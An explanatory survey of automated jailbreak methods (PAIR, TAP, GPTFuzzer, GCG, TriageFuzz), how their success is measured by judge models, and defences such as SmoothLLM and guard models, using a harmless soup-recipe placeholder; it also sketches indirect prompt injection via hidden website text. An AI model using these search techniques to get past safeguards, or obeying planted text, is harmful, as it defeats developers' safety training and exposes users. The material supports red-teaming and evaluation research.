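# Direct and indirect automated jailbreak attacks: rule-based, translation-based and self-learning methods

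## Automated jailbreaks and the definitions of direct and indirect attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, which includes material on fraud and explosives. Developers then train the model further, using human preferences and feedback from other models, to follow instructions and decline certain kinds of request. This refusal training leaves most of the earlier capabilities in place, and a model that refuses a request in one wording may answer it in another. An automated jailbreak is a program that searches for such a wording without a person writing each attempt.

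*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a more exact definition. An attacker starts with a prompt P that asks for restricted behaviour, which safety training taught the model to avoid. The attacker then submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to P. A wrong answer can still count, because Wei and colleagues did not score the replies for quality or accuracy. Researchers have since argued a good deal over that choice.

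### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

Wei and colleagues propose that safety training fails in two ways, the first of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make safety conflict with the other two goals. In one test, the researchers instructed the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction is harmless alone, so training favours obeying it, and a refusal is very unlikely after such an opening. When they replaced the phrase with a bare greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful content that the original phrase had elicited. In another test, they prohibited the words models usually use to refuse. When they reversed the rules to encourage apologies, the model showed no restricted behaviour on any prompt in the dataset.

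The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers much more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so the model can read some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. Large models learn Base64 from web text, but safety training probably contains few harmful requests written in it. The same reasoning applies to ciphers, sensitive words split into pieces, and translation into other languages.

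A single attack can exploit both weaknesses. The Base64 attack worked best when the prompt also asked for an encoded reply. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that a readable opening steers the model towards refusing. The agreeing phrase also exploits the influence of a reply's opening on the rest of the reply.

To test the two ideas, Wei and colleagues built attacks from them and ran these on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 prompts adapted from the developers' own adversarial testing, and ran the best attacks on 317 further prompts. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the prompts overall. Those models are now outdated, but the argument still applies. Wei and colleagues expected that larger models would not solve the problem, because competing objectives come from the training goal itself and a more capable model has more abilities for safety training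 to miss.

The two explanations in *Jailbroken*, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, are useful because they generate working attacks. They may still be wrong about what happens inside the model, since the experiments looked only at replies. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for the failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalisation and tests compound attacks, on the hypothesis that a model that withstands several techniques individually may fail when an attacker combines them.

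### From hand-written prompts to a search loop

Users wrote the first jailbreaks, which were elaborate role-play scenarios shared on social media, and developers updated their models in response. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tested ten of the most popular templates from one collection. The templates averaged 56% success against Vicuna-13B, an open model with weak safeguards, but only 3% against a version of GPT-4, and they failed entirely against Llama 2 and Claude 2.1. Attackers therefore needed new prompts, and in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, Xu and Parhi (2025) write that research turned to automation because of the labour of designing and validating them.

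One early automated method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), appends a string of tokens, the word fragments a model reads, to the request and uses the target model's gradients to choose them. The string is usually gibberish to a human reader. Chao and colleagues report that their GCG runs used around 256,000 queries per request. They wanted readable prompts with far fewer queries, and their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), uses another language model to write the prompts.

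A harmless placeholder shows how such a search runs. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the recipe for a restaurant's tomato soup. That model is the target model. The attack then goes through a cycle:

1. An attacker model, a language model with instructions to get the recipe, writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies, perhaps with a polite refusal.
3. A judge, which is another model or a simpler classifier, reads the prompt and the reply and returns 1 for a successful jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
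4. After a 0, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new prompt in the light of them.

On the next round, the target might describe the history of the soup but give no quantities. The judge then returns 0 again, and the attacker model adjusts again. This cycle, called the refinement loop, stops when the judge returns 1 or the attack has used up its query budget, the maximum number of prompts it may send to the target for one request.

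Chao and colleagues define the task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a reply that the target generates from P. This condition doesn't include the recipe itself, so the search moves towards whatever replies the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly classifies a description of soup as a recipe, the search will move towards descriptions of soup.

Attacks also differ in how much of the target they can see. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 272 studies of prompt security, define three levels:

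- **Black-box access** means that the attacker sends inputs and sees outputs, and nothing else.
- **Gray-box access** adds limited signals, such as the log probabilities that the model assigns to words.
- **White-box access** opens up the architecture, the parameters and the gradients.

PAIR needs only black-box access to the target model, while GCG needs white-box access. These terms describe access to the target only, so an attacker who has all the weights of the attacker model may still have black-box access to the target. Companies that sell a model through an interface usually keep its weights private, so a white-box attack can reach such a model only by transfer, when a prompt found against an open model also works on the closed one.

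### Xu and Parhi's scheme

Xu and Parhi sort automated jailbreaks into two classes. Direct attacks "automatically generate the jailbreaking prompts and iteratively refine these prompts by ML models" to get past the restrictions. Indirect attacks "employ deception and hidden strategies to bypass the restrictions" instead of submitting the harmful prompt openly. The definitions use different criteria, since the first concerns how an attacker produces the prompt and the second what the prompt reveals.

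Within these classes they distinguish five categories, with eleven methods as examples.

| Class | Category | What sets it apart | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Rule-based | A language model refines prompts by preset strategies | GPTFuzzer, PAIR, TAP |
| Direct | Translation-based | The request goes in as a translation into a low-resource language, one with little text in the training data | Low-resource-language attacks, MultiJail |
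| Direct | Self-learning | A language model improves its own attack strategies over repeated cycles | J2 |
| Indirect | Implicit | The surrounding context disguises the intent of the request | Puzzler, Persona Modulation, PAP, RACE |
| Indirect | Cognitive manipulation | The prompt borrows from the psychology of human misjudgment | DIE |

The categories are uneven in size, and two of them rest on a single method each.

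"Direct" and "indirect" have an older use in computer security, for types of prompt injection. Xu and Parhi distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which gets past a model's safeguards. Prompt injection exploits models' difficulty in telling a developer's instructions from other text in their input, and aims to make the model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction into the application. In an indirect one, the attacker plants it in a web page, email or document that the model later reads for someone else. For example, a hotel might hide text on its website so that travel assistants recommend it. This is an indirect prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because models have no reason to refuse to recommend a hotel. An indirect jailbreak, as Xu and Parhi use the term, hides the purpose of the request, and the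 attacker usually types it into the chat.

### Attack success rate

Papers usually report a jailbreak's attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the judge records at least one successful jailbreak within the query budget. A request with one successful jailbreak in ninety attempts therefore counts the same as a request with ninety.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) consider the simplest case, in which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, this chance is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, with no improvement in the attack. The formula illustrates the effect but doesn't forecast real results, because real requests differ in difficulty and a refinement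 loop uses failed attempts to improve later ones.

They also tested Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak, sending it 50 unaltered harmful requests a hundred times each at the default randomness setting of a common tool for running open models. A single try per request had produced no successes, but over a hundred tries, a judge model based on Qwen3 recorded at least one success for half of the requests. An informal manual check put the share at about 42%. An attack that makes many attempts should therefore be compared with sending the unaltered request many times, not just once.

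Hong and colleagues add that the attack success rate also depends on the target, the access level, the sample of requests and the attack's settings. They also found that a low rate can mean the target failed to carry out a transformed request, so a model that cannot decode a cipher will look well defended against attacks that use ciphers.

### How the judge changes the result

As Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the earliest judges counted a reply as a successful jailbreak if it did not begin with a stock refusal from a set list. Some researchers reused classifiers built to detect toxic language, which can miss a harmful answer written in neutral prose. Most now use a capable language model as the judge.

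Chao and colleagues tested six judges before choosing one for PAIR. They collected 100 prompt-response pairs, about half of them jailbreaks, and had three expert annotators label each one. The annotators agreed 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the truth. Two error rates then describe a judge. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it counts as jailbreaks, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of real jailbreaks that it misses. Nguyen and colleagues give the formula that links these errors to the figure a paper would report, here in terms of the FNR:

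measured rate = (1 − FNR) × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The last two columns of the table apply the formula to the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured.

| Judge | Agreement with annotators | FPR | FNR | Measured rate if the true rate is 50% | Measured rate if the true rate is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% | 54.5% | 23.7% |
| Trojan Detection Challenge classifier | 81% | 11% | 30% | 40.5% | 16.9% |
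| Refusal-phrase rule from GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% | 53.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% | 30.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% | 28.0% | 11.2% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

Suppose exactly half of a set of replies are jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open guard model (a classifier that screens prompts or replies for harmful content), correctly flags 53% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 7% of the other replies, so it flags 30% of the whole set (26.5% plus 3.5%). GPT-4 flags 54.5% of the same set. If two papers reported these figures for the same attack, a reader would conclude that the attack had nearly doubled in strength.

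Whether a judge overstates or understates attack success also depends on the true success rate. Llama Guard overstates it when fewer than about 13% of replies are jailbreaks and understates it above that point. For GPT-4, the switch happens near 70%. GPT-4 agrees with the annotators most often, but when the true rate is 10%, its estimate is more than double that. Llama Guard's estimate at the same rate is almost right because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. None of these figures is precise, because the sample contains only about fifty jailbreaks and changing the verdict on one moves the false negative rate by about two points.

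Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge because they preferred undercounting jailbreaks to counting harmless replies as successes, and because they wanted a judge that others could run themselves.

The formula applies to one reply per request, but attacks with a refinement loop can generate many. On that basis, Llama Guard would give a success rate of only 53% even if every reply were a jailbreak. Yet PAIR scored 88% against Vicuna with Llama Guard as its judge. PAIR could send up to 90 prompts per request, so it could try again if the judge missed a jailbreak, but a single false positive ended the search and counted as a success. Repeated attempts therefore make up for false negatives but add more chances for a false positive. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1%, given 50 independent chances to err on each request, would count an attack that never worked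 as successful on about 39.5% of requests.

Real errors are not independent. If they were, the same calculation would give a false success on more than 99% of requests for a 7% FPR over 90 prompts, yet PAIR scored 0% against Claude 2.1 with that judge. Presumably a judge seldom misreads a flat refusal and makes most of its mistakes on evasive or half-compliant replies. Evaluating an attack therefore requires the FPR on the kind of reply it tends to produce, which a general sample of 100 pairs cannot provide.

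Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and applied three judges: a refusal-phrase rule, a fine-tuned classifier, and Qwen3 following the written instructions of StrongREJECT, which scores a reply on whether it refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Attacks in low-resource languages had an average success rate of 96.0% under the phrase rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under Qwen3. They ranked first of the eight on two of the judges and last on the third. This is partly because, in 31 of its 50 final replies, Vicuna treated the prompt as a translation exercise and translated the request back into English. In the soup example, the target would have answered "How do I make the tomato soup?", which doesn't refuse the request but doesn't give a recipe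 either.

Strictness alone does not explain how Qwen3 differed from the other two judges. PAP, which rewrites requests with persuasion techniques, averaged 6.7% under the classifier and 52.7% under Qwen3. Qwen3's verdicts are not a neutral standard either, because nobody had checked them against human labels in this setting and the same model helped to write the PAP prompts and guide PAIR.

### Better judges, and what counts as success

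Newer judges agree more closely with human labels. Mu compared six of them on two sets of English replies. On JailbreakQR, a set of 400 labelled pairs, JADES did best, with 92.3% accuracy and an FPR of 5.8%. It breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. The other set, JailMeter-Eva, leaves out refusals and keeps the 330 harder cases. The judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, reached 85.5% accuracy on this set but only 64.7% precision, because human annotators rejected more than a third of the successes it reported.

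These scores also depend on the test conditions. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27% accuracy for its own judge on JailMeter-Eva, but when Mu ran all the judges that need a general-purpose model on the same one, JADES led with 95.2%. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) ran JADES with a different underlying model on the 262 JailbreakQR pairs that have a clear yes-or-no label, and its accuracy fell to 81.3%.

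Attack prompts make judging harder because they draw out encoded, fictional or otherwise odd replies. The judge ensemble in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) passes 16.4% of hazardous replies as safe and flags 37.9% of safe replies as hazardous, although it was the best balanced of the candidates its developers tested. By the formula above, a system that gave hazardous replies 10% of the time would have a measured rate of about 42%. The benchmark therefore grades systems against a fixed reference under the same judge, and the paper cautions against treating its absolute rates as precise.

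Wu and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to a judge that matches human labels perfectly. Most judges check whether a reply looks like compliance, but such a reply can still be wrong, as when the target confidently gives a soup recipe that leaves out the tomatoes. Wu and colleagues' method, SEAV, splits a reply into steps, checks each step against web search, checks that their order is workable, and then scores whether a person could follow the procedure.

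The test used 154 replies in which models had deliberately put errors into harmful-looking answers. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks, JADES 79.2%, and an ordinary language-model judge 57.8%. SEAV did better but still accepted 42.2%. Nobody separately verified that all 154 replies were wrong.

Wu and colleagues then used SEAV to recheck multi-step replies that four public datasets had labelled as successes. SEAV rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench (51.0%), 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix (34.7%), 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz (22.1%) and none of 77 from JailbreakQR. No third party has judged whether SEAV or the earlier labels were right, but the disagreements suggest that many published success rates count replies that would not have helped anyone.

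Whether that makes the rates wrong depends on how they are used. A developer checking whether refusal training held only needs to see whether the model starts to comply, even if the recipe it gives is bad. Someone estimating the harm a jailbreak could do also needs to know whether the recipe works. Wu and colleagues accept both uses. For some requests, such as synthesis routes for chemical weapons, they would consider the model to have failed if it gave any reply other than a refusal, whether or not the reply was correct.

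## Rule-based attacks: an attacker model refines prompts by a fixed procedure

Xu and Parhi's rule-based category contains GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP. In all three, a language model writes the text, and "rule-based" refers to the procedure around that model. The designers decide beforehand which strategies the model may try, how many variants it writes, which variants go forward and when the search stops. These rules don't change as the attack works through more requests. A self-learning attacker uses what it learned from earlier attempts to change its strategies.

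### GPTFuzzer: altering templates that people wrote

GPTFuzzer takes its method from fuzzing, a way of testing software. A fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs, watches for crashes, and keeps the inputs that caused new behaviour as material for further changes. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, put a language model in the program's place and used jailbreak templates as the inputs. A template is a scenario with an empty slot for a question. The search starts from a pool of 77 templates written by people, which serve as its seeds, and repeats four steps:

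1. It selects a template from the pool.
2. ChatGPT alters the template in one of five ways: it writes a new one in the same style, merges two templates, adds text at the front, shortens the template or rephrases it.
3. The program puts the question into the slot and sends the result to the target model.
4. A judge reads the reply. If it finds a jailbreak, the new template joins the pool. Otherwise the program discards it.

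In the soup example, each cycle changes only the scenario and puts the question "How do I make the tomato soup?" into the slot word for word. Yu and colleagues call this a weakness because a keyword filter could catch the question whatever text surrounds it.

The judge is a small classifier that the researchers trained on ChatGPT replies they had labelled by hand. Its labels matched theirs on 96% of the held-out replies. Those replies also came from ChatGPT and the original 77 templates, so the figure may not hold for other models or altered templates.

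Templates differ greatly in strength and every trial costs a query, so the first step matters more than it might seem. One standard selection rule, the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each template as follows:

score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, N is the number of cycles, n is the number of times the search has picked this template, and c is a constant. The first term favours templates that have worked, and the second favours those the search has seldom tried. Suppose c is 0.5 and N is 30. A template with an average reward of 0.6 after 24 picks scores 0.86, while one with an average of 0.4 after 6 picks scores 0.89, so the search tries the second one next despite its lower average.

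Yu and colleagues worried that UCB would spend too long on the descendants of an early success. Their own rule, MCTS-Explore, arranges the templates in a tree, with each new template under the one it came from. The search starts at the root, moves to the best-scoring child at each step, and usually picks the template at the end of the branch. To avoid staying with one group of descendants, the search sometimes stops early and picks an older template, and the rule gives less credit for successes far down a branch.

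In a comparison of the selection rules on Llama 2-7B, with 100 questions and 50,000 queries in all, the best single template that MCTS-Explore found worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 55% for UCB, 37% for random selection and 29% for taking the templates in turn. The best of the original 77 templates had worked on 20%. Using a variety of alterations also helped. Merging templates, the best of the five operations when used alone, reached only 47%.

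The original templates had failed on 46 of the 100 questions. GPTFuzzer then attacked each of these separately, with up to 500 queries per question, and its success depended heavily on the seeds:

| Seeds | Questions jailbroken | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five best templates against Llama 2 | 46 of 46 | 22.5 |
| Templates that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 105.6 |
| All 77 templates | 43 of 46 | 177.5 |
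| Templates that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 358.9 |

The bottom row is the most informative for a developer. A model that resists every template in a collection may still comply with altered versions, so training it to refuse the published templates is not enough.

The templates also transferred to models that had not been part of the search. Yu and colleagues searched against three models at once, then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions. At least one of the five worked on more than 60% of the questions for GPT-4 and about 90% for Claude 2. An attacker can therefore send tens of thousands of queries to open models and only five per question to the closed one. However, the templates tend to resemble the ones they were derived from, and Yu and colleagues concede that the method seldom finds a new kind of attack.

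### PAIR: many short conversations

PAIR uses the basic loop from the soup example. Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for the attacker model, based on role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority, instead of giving it a stock of templates. Each set contains examples, with explanations of why they might work. Before each new prompt, the attacker model also writes a short assessment of how the last one failed and what to change.

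The attacker model keeps a history of every earlier prompt, reply and score. The target receives each prompt without this history, so its earlier refusals don't affect its next reply. In the soup recipe example, the attacker model's history might include two failed approaches, while the target receives the third as if it were the first message.

PAIR runs many such conversations, or streams, in parallel and stops when any stream succeeds. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of at most 3 prompts each, for a query budget of 90 prompts per request. They tested PAIR on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker and Llama Guard as the judge.

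| Target | Success rate | Average queries when successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

GCG reached a success rate of 56% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama 2, using about 256,000 queries per request (500 rounds of 512 candidate strings). It took 1.8 hours on a specialised graphics processor, while PAIR took 34 seconds on Vicuna and cost about three cents. Because PAIR was cheap and needed no special hardware, more people could run such an attack.

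The "twenty queries" in the paper's title is an average over successes only. A failed request uses all 90 prompts, so running PAIR on GPT-4 with new requests would take about 58 prompts per request on average (0.48 × 23.7 + 0.52 × 90). For Llama 2, it would take about 89.

Because the prompts are readable, they transfer better than GCG's strings in most cases. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% for GCG. Chao and colleagues attribute this to similar training data, which would give different models similar weaknesses. Transfer to Llama 2 and the two Claude models was 2% or less.

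### TAP: branching and pruning

In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) identified two faults in PAIR. The streams all start from the same instructions and an empty history, so many of the opening prompts were nearly identical. Most of the attacker model's prompts also drifted from the request. An attacker model meant to obtain the soup recipe might end up asking about the history of soup, which the target will readily answer. The chance of an off-topic prompt was up to 50% higher after another off-topic prompt than after an on-topic one.

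Their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), builds a tree of prompts layer by layer:

1. **Branch.** The attacker model writes four variations of each prompt it has kept, using the history of that branch.
2. **Prune by topic.** An evaluator model discards variations that no longer ask for what the original request asked for. These never reach the target.
3. **Query and score.** The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
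4. **Prune by score.** If no reply gets a 10, the ten prompts with the highest scores go on to the next layer.

The tree can grow to ten layers, so the attack uses at most 400 prompts (10 kept prompts × 4 variations × 10 layers). PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no pruning.

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection, using Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. The average number of queries in this comparison includes the failures.

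| Target | TAP: success | TAP: queries | PAIR: success | PAIR: queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2-7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

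(The paper's introduction gives 37.7 queries for PAIR on GPT-4, but its results table lists that number under GPT-3.5.)

TAP could send several hundred queries in this test, while PAIR was apparently capped at 60, since it averaged exactly 60.0 on Llama 2 without a single success. The difference hardly matters on most targets, where TAP averaged fewer than 30 queries. But on Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged almost twice PAIR's apparent cap, so the table doesn't show which method would do better there with the same query limit.

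The size of TAP's lead over PAIR also depends on the judge. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP led by 18 points on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 40 points when GPT-4 was the judge.

PAIR scores 60% on GPT-4 in this table and 48% in the earlier one. The attack need not have changed, because the two tests used different requests, judges and versions of GPT-4. For the 48% result, Chao and colleagues judged responses with Llama Guard, which misses nearly half of all jailbreaks, while Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4, which catches most of them but also flags some responses that aren't jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues also attacked a January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, and their 48% is close to the 44% that Mehrotra and colleagues found for an earlier GPT-4 Turbo. On the same 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna as the attacker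 model, Chao and colleagues reported 62% for GPT-4, close to the 60% in this table.

### Breadth against depth

A search with a fixed query budget has to divide it between starting new conversations and refining prompts in existing ones. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on Vicuna with conversations of up to twelve prompts and found that it succeeded most often on the first or second prompt. In conversations of more than fifty prompts, performance fell because the attacker model began to repeat itself. They therefore preferred thirty short conversations to a few long ones.

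PAIR seems to succeed largely by drawing many different opening prompts. The attacker writes its first prompt before it receives any feedback from the target, so refinement plays no part when that prompt succeeds. Removing the written assessment of each failure lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, which is little more than the difference between two runs of the unchanged method (93% in this test and 88% in the main one). Removing the examples from the attacker's instructions had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 76%.

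TAP tries to get breadth without the repetition, by branching from conversations that have already gone in different directions. Mehrotra and colleagues tested each part of the method on GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching, 40 repeats | 48% | 33.1 |

Without topic pruning, the attack needed about two and a half times as many queries and still succeeded less often. Pruning saves queries and also keeps off-topic prompts from taking up places in the tree. Only ten prompts survive each layer, so enough off-topic prompts can push out all the on-topic ones.

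The 36-point drop is weaker evidence for branching than it appears. The version without branching ran up to 40 times per request, and any success counted. Even if all its queries went to the 52% of requests that failed, each of those requests would have received about 64 queries, or fewer than two per run, although each run could go ten layers deep. Most runs presumably ended as soon as the evaluator rejected their only prompt as off-topic. The test therefore shows that topic pruning needs branching, but not how a single long conversation would have done with the same number of queries.

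### Weak attackers and strong targets

A more capable attacker model does not always make a better attack. In Chao and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, PAIR had a success rate of 88% with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with the much smaller Vicuna-13B and 69% with GPT-3.5. They suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse because its safety training may make it less willing to write jailbreaks, and because it more often broke the format that the program needed. With an open model, the researchers could force the right format by writing the start of the attacker's reply, but GPT-3.5's interface did not allow that.

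Role-play accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 successes on Vicuna when Chao and colleagues ran each set of instructions separately, and appeals to authority generally did worst. The attacker model cannot add a fourth strategy to its instructions, so PAIR would lose most of its effectiveness against a target well trained to resist role-play.

Llama 2 seems to have been such a target, as PAIR succeeded on at most 10% of requests (in its designers' own AdvBench test) and TAP on at most 4%. Yet GPTFuzzer eventually succeeded on every question that the 77 original templates had failed on, and GCG, with access to the weights, reached 54% on the AdvBench requests despite its 2% on JailbreakBench. The judges and requests differ too much between tests to rank the attacks. A low score for one attack shows that the model resists that attack's strategies within that budget, but another attack may still succeed.

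TAP had a 60% success rate against Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024. This was the lowest rate for any closed model in that test, and the attack used an average of 116 prompts per request. A company that counts failed attempts and suspends accounts could stop many of those searches before they succeeded, but none of these experiments included such monitoring.

### SmoothLLM and guard models

Developers can also add defences around the model. SmoothLLM, by four of PAIR's six authors, makes several copies of each incoming prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and decides the answer by a majority vote over the replies. The idea is that a jailbreak may depend on its exact wording, while the model can still understand an ordinary question with a few typing errors, such as "How do I mkae the tomato soup?"

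A perplexity filter takes a simpler approach. Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text, and the filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold. Chao and colleagues tried both defences, using ten copies and a 10% change rate for SmoothLLM:

| Attack and target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 88% | 39% | 81% |
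| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 48% | 25% | 40% |
| GCG on Vicuna | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| GCG on GPT-3.5 (by transfer) | 57% | 0% | 1% |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM both stop nearly all GCG attacks, whose strings are gibberish and stop working when a few characters change. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, so they mostly pass the perplexity filter, although GPT-3.5 is an unexplained exception. SmoothLLM roughly halves PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

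These figures probably overstate how well the defences work. Chao and colleagues found the prompts by attacking undefended models and then replayed them against defended ones. A real attacker would run the loop against the defended system, and the attacker model would use SmoothLLM's refusals to refine its prompts, as it does with any others. SmoothLLM also adds computation for the developer, who must generate ten replies for every prompt.

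Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP and PAIR against models protected by Llama Guard, which checked each prompt and reply and replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a stock refusal. TAP's success rate fell only from 90% to 84% on GPT-4 and from 84% to 80% on GPT-4 Turbo. PAIR's fell further, from 60% to 39% on GPT-4 and from 44% to 22% on GPT-4 Turbo.

The loop helps explain why the guard did so little against TAP. When the guard blocks a reply, the attack gets a refusal and continues. If the guard misses a fair share of jailbreaks, as Llama Guard did in Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges, the search has to produce only a few more before one gets past it. The query counts fit this account, since TAP's average on GPT-4o rose from 16.2 to 50.0 with the guard in place while its success rate barely changed.

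The individual numbers are noisy, however. PAIR's success rate on Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% to 48% with the guard added, and there is no obvious way a filter that can only block replies could cause that. Each figure is based on 50 requests, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Attacks on a small query budget

Later work on fuzzing has tried to remove the need for existing templates and reduce the number of queries. *Papillon* (2024) describes a fuzzer that starts with no templates. It makes a few initial attempts on each question, sets aside the questions on which these succeed, and builds question-specific templates for the rest. A second judge checks that a harmful reply answers the question. The paper reports success rates above 80% on GPT-4 and 74% on Gemini Pro, and 78% on GPT-4 when prompts were limited to 100 tokens. Two more fuzzers, TurboFuzzLLM and JBFuzz, followed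 in 2025, both with efficiency as a stated aim.

*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks limited to 10 to 25 prompts. Companies cap how often customers can send requests, charge for each one, and may suspend accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks, so an attack that needs hundreds of prompts is of little use.

Their method, TriageFuzz, rests on the idea that a few words cause most refusals. In the soup example, "recipe" might matter a great deal and "please" hardly at all, so rewriting the whole prompt wastes queries. The attacker can't look inside the target to find the sensitive words, but can look inside an open model, which Chen and colleagues call a surrogate. The attack then works as follows:

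1. The surrogate's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each token, give an estimate of each token's contribution to a refusal.
2. An attacker model groups the high-scoring tokens into one to three phrases and rewrites those, changing the rest only as grammar requires.
3. The target answers the new variants. If one succeeds, the search ends.
4. Otherwise a small classifier, trained on the surrogate's internal states, estimates how likely each variant is to meet a refusal. Variants with a lower estimate receive more of the next round's rewrites.

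The fourth step allocates rewrites among the prompts by a formula. Each prompt's share of the next round is proportional to exp(−s/τ), where s is the estimated tendency to refuse that prompt and τ controls how strongly the search favours the best candidates. If τ is 0.5 and two variants score 0.2 and 0.9, the first gets about 80% of the rewrites. GPTFuzzer records only that a template failed, whereas this formula also uses the degree of failure, without requiring another query.

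This assumes that different models refuse for similar reasons. Chen and colleagues found that the refusal estimates of most pairs of models had a rank correlation close to 0.9. The test mixed harmful and harmless prompts, so part of the agreement comes from every model being able to tell the two apart. Better evidence is that the attack's success changed by only about two to four points across three different surrogates.

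They compared TriageFuzz with the older methods on requests from HarmBench, another common collection, with a classifier as the judge. These are the success rates on closed models with 25 queries per request:

| Target | GPTFuzzer | TAP | PAIR | TriageFuzz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.0% | 58.0% | 74.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 24.5% | 28.0% | 80.5% |

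The small query budget reverses the ranking of PAIR and TAP. If no prompts are off-topic, TAP's first two layers use 20 queries (4, then 16), leaving few for the deeper layers, where pruning by score helps. GPTFuzzer starts with 77 seeds, too many to try even once each within the budget. On six small open models, the ranking of PAIR and TAP varied, and TriageFuzz performed best on all six. On Gemma-7B, TriageFuzz reached 90% success with 18 queries, while the best older method needed 62.

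Chen and colleagues set every model to give its single most likely output, with no randomness, which may have put the older methods at a disadvantage. PAIR normally relies on randomness to make its parallel streams differ, and so does TAP when it writes four variations of one prompt. If the setting also applied to their attacker models, many of their 25 queries would have been duplicates.

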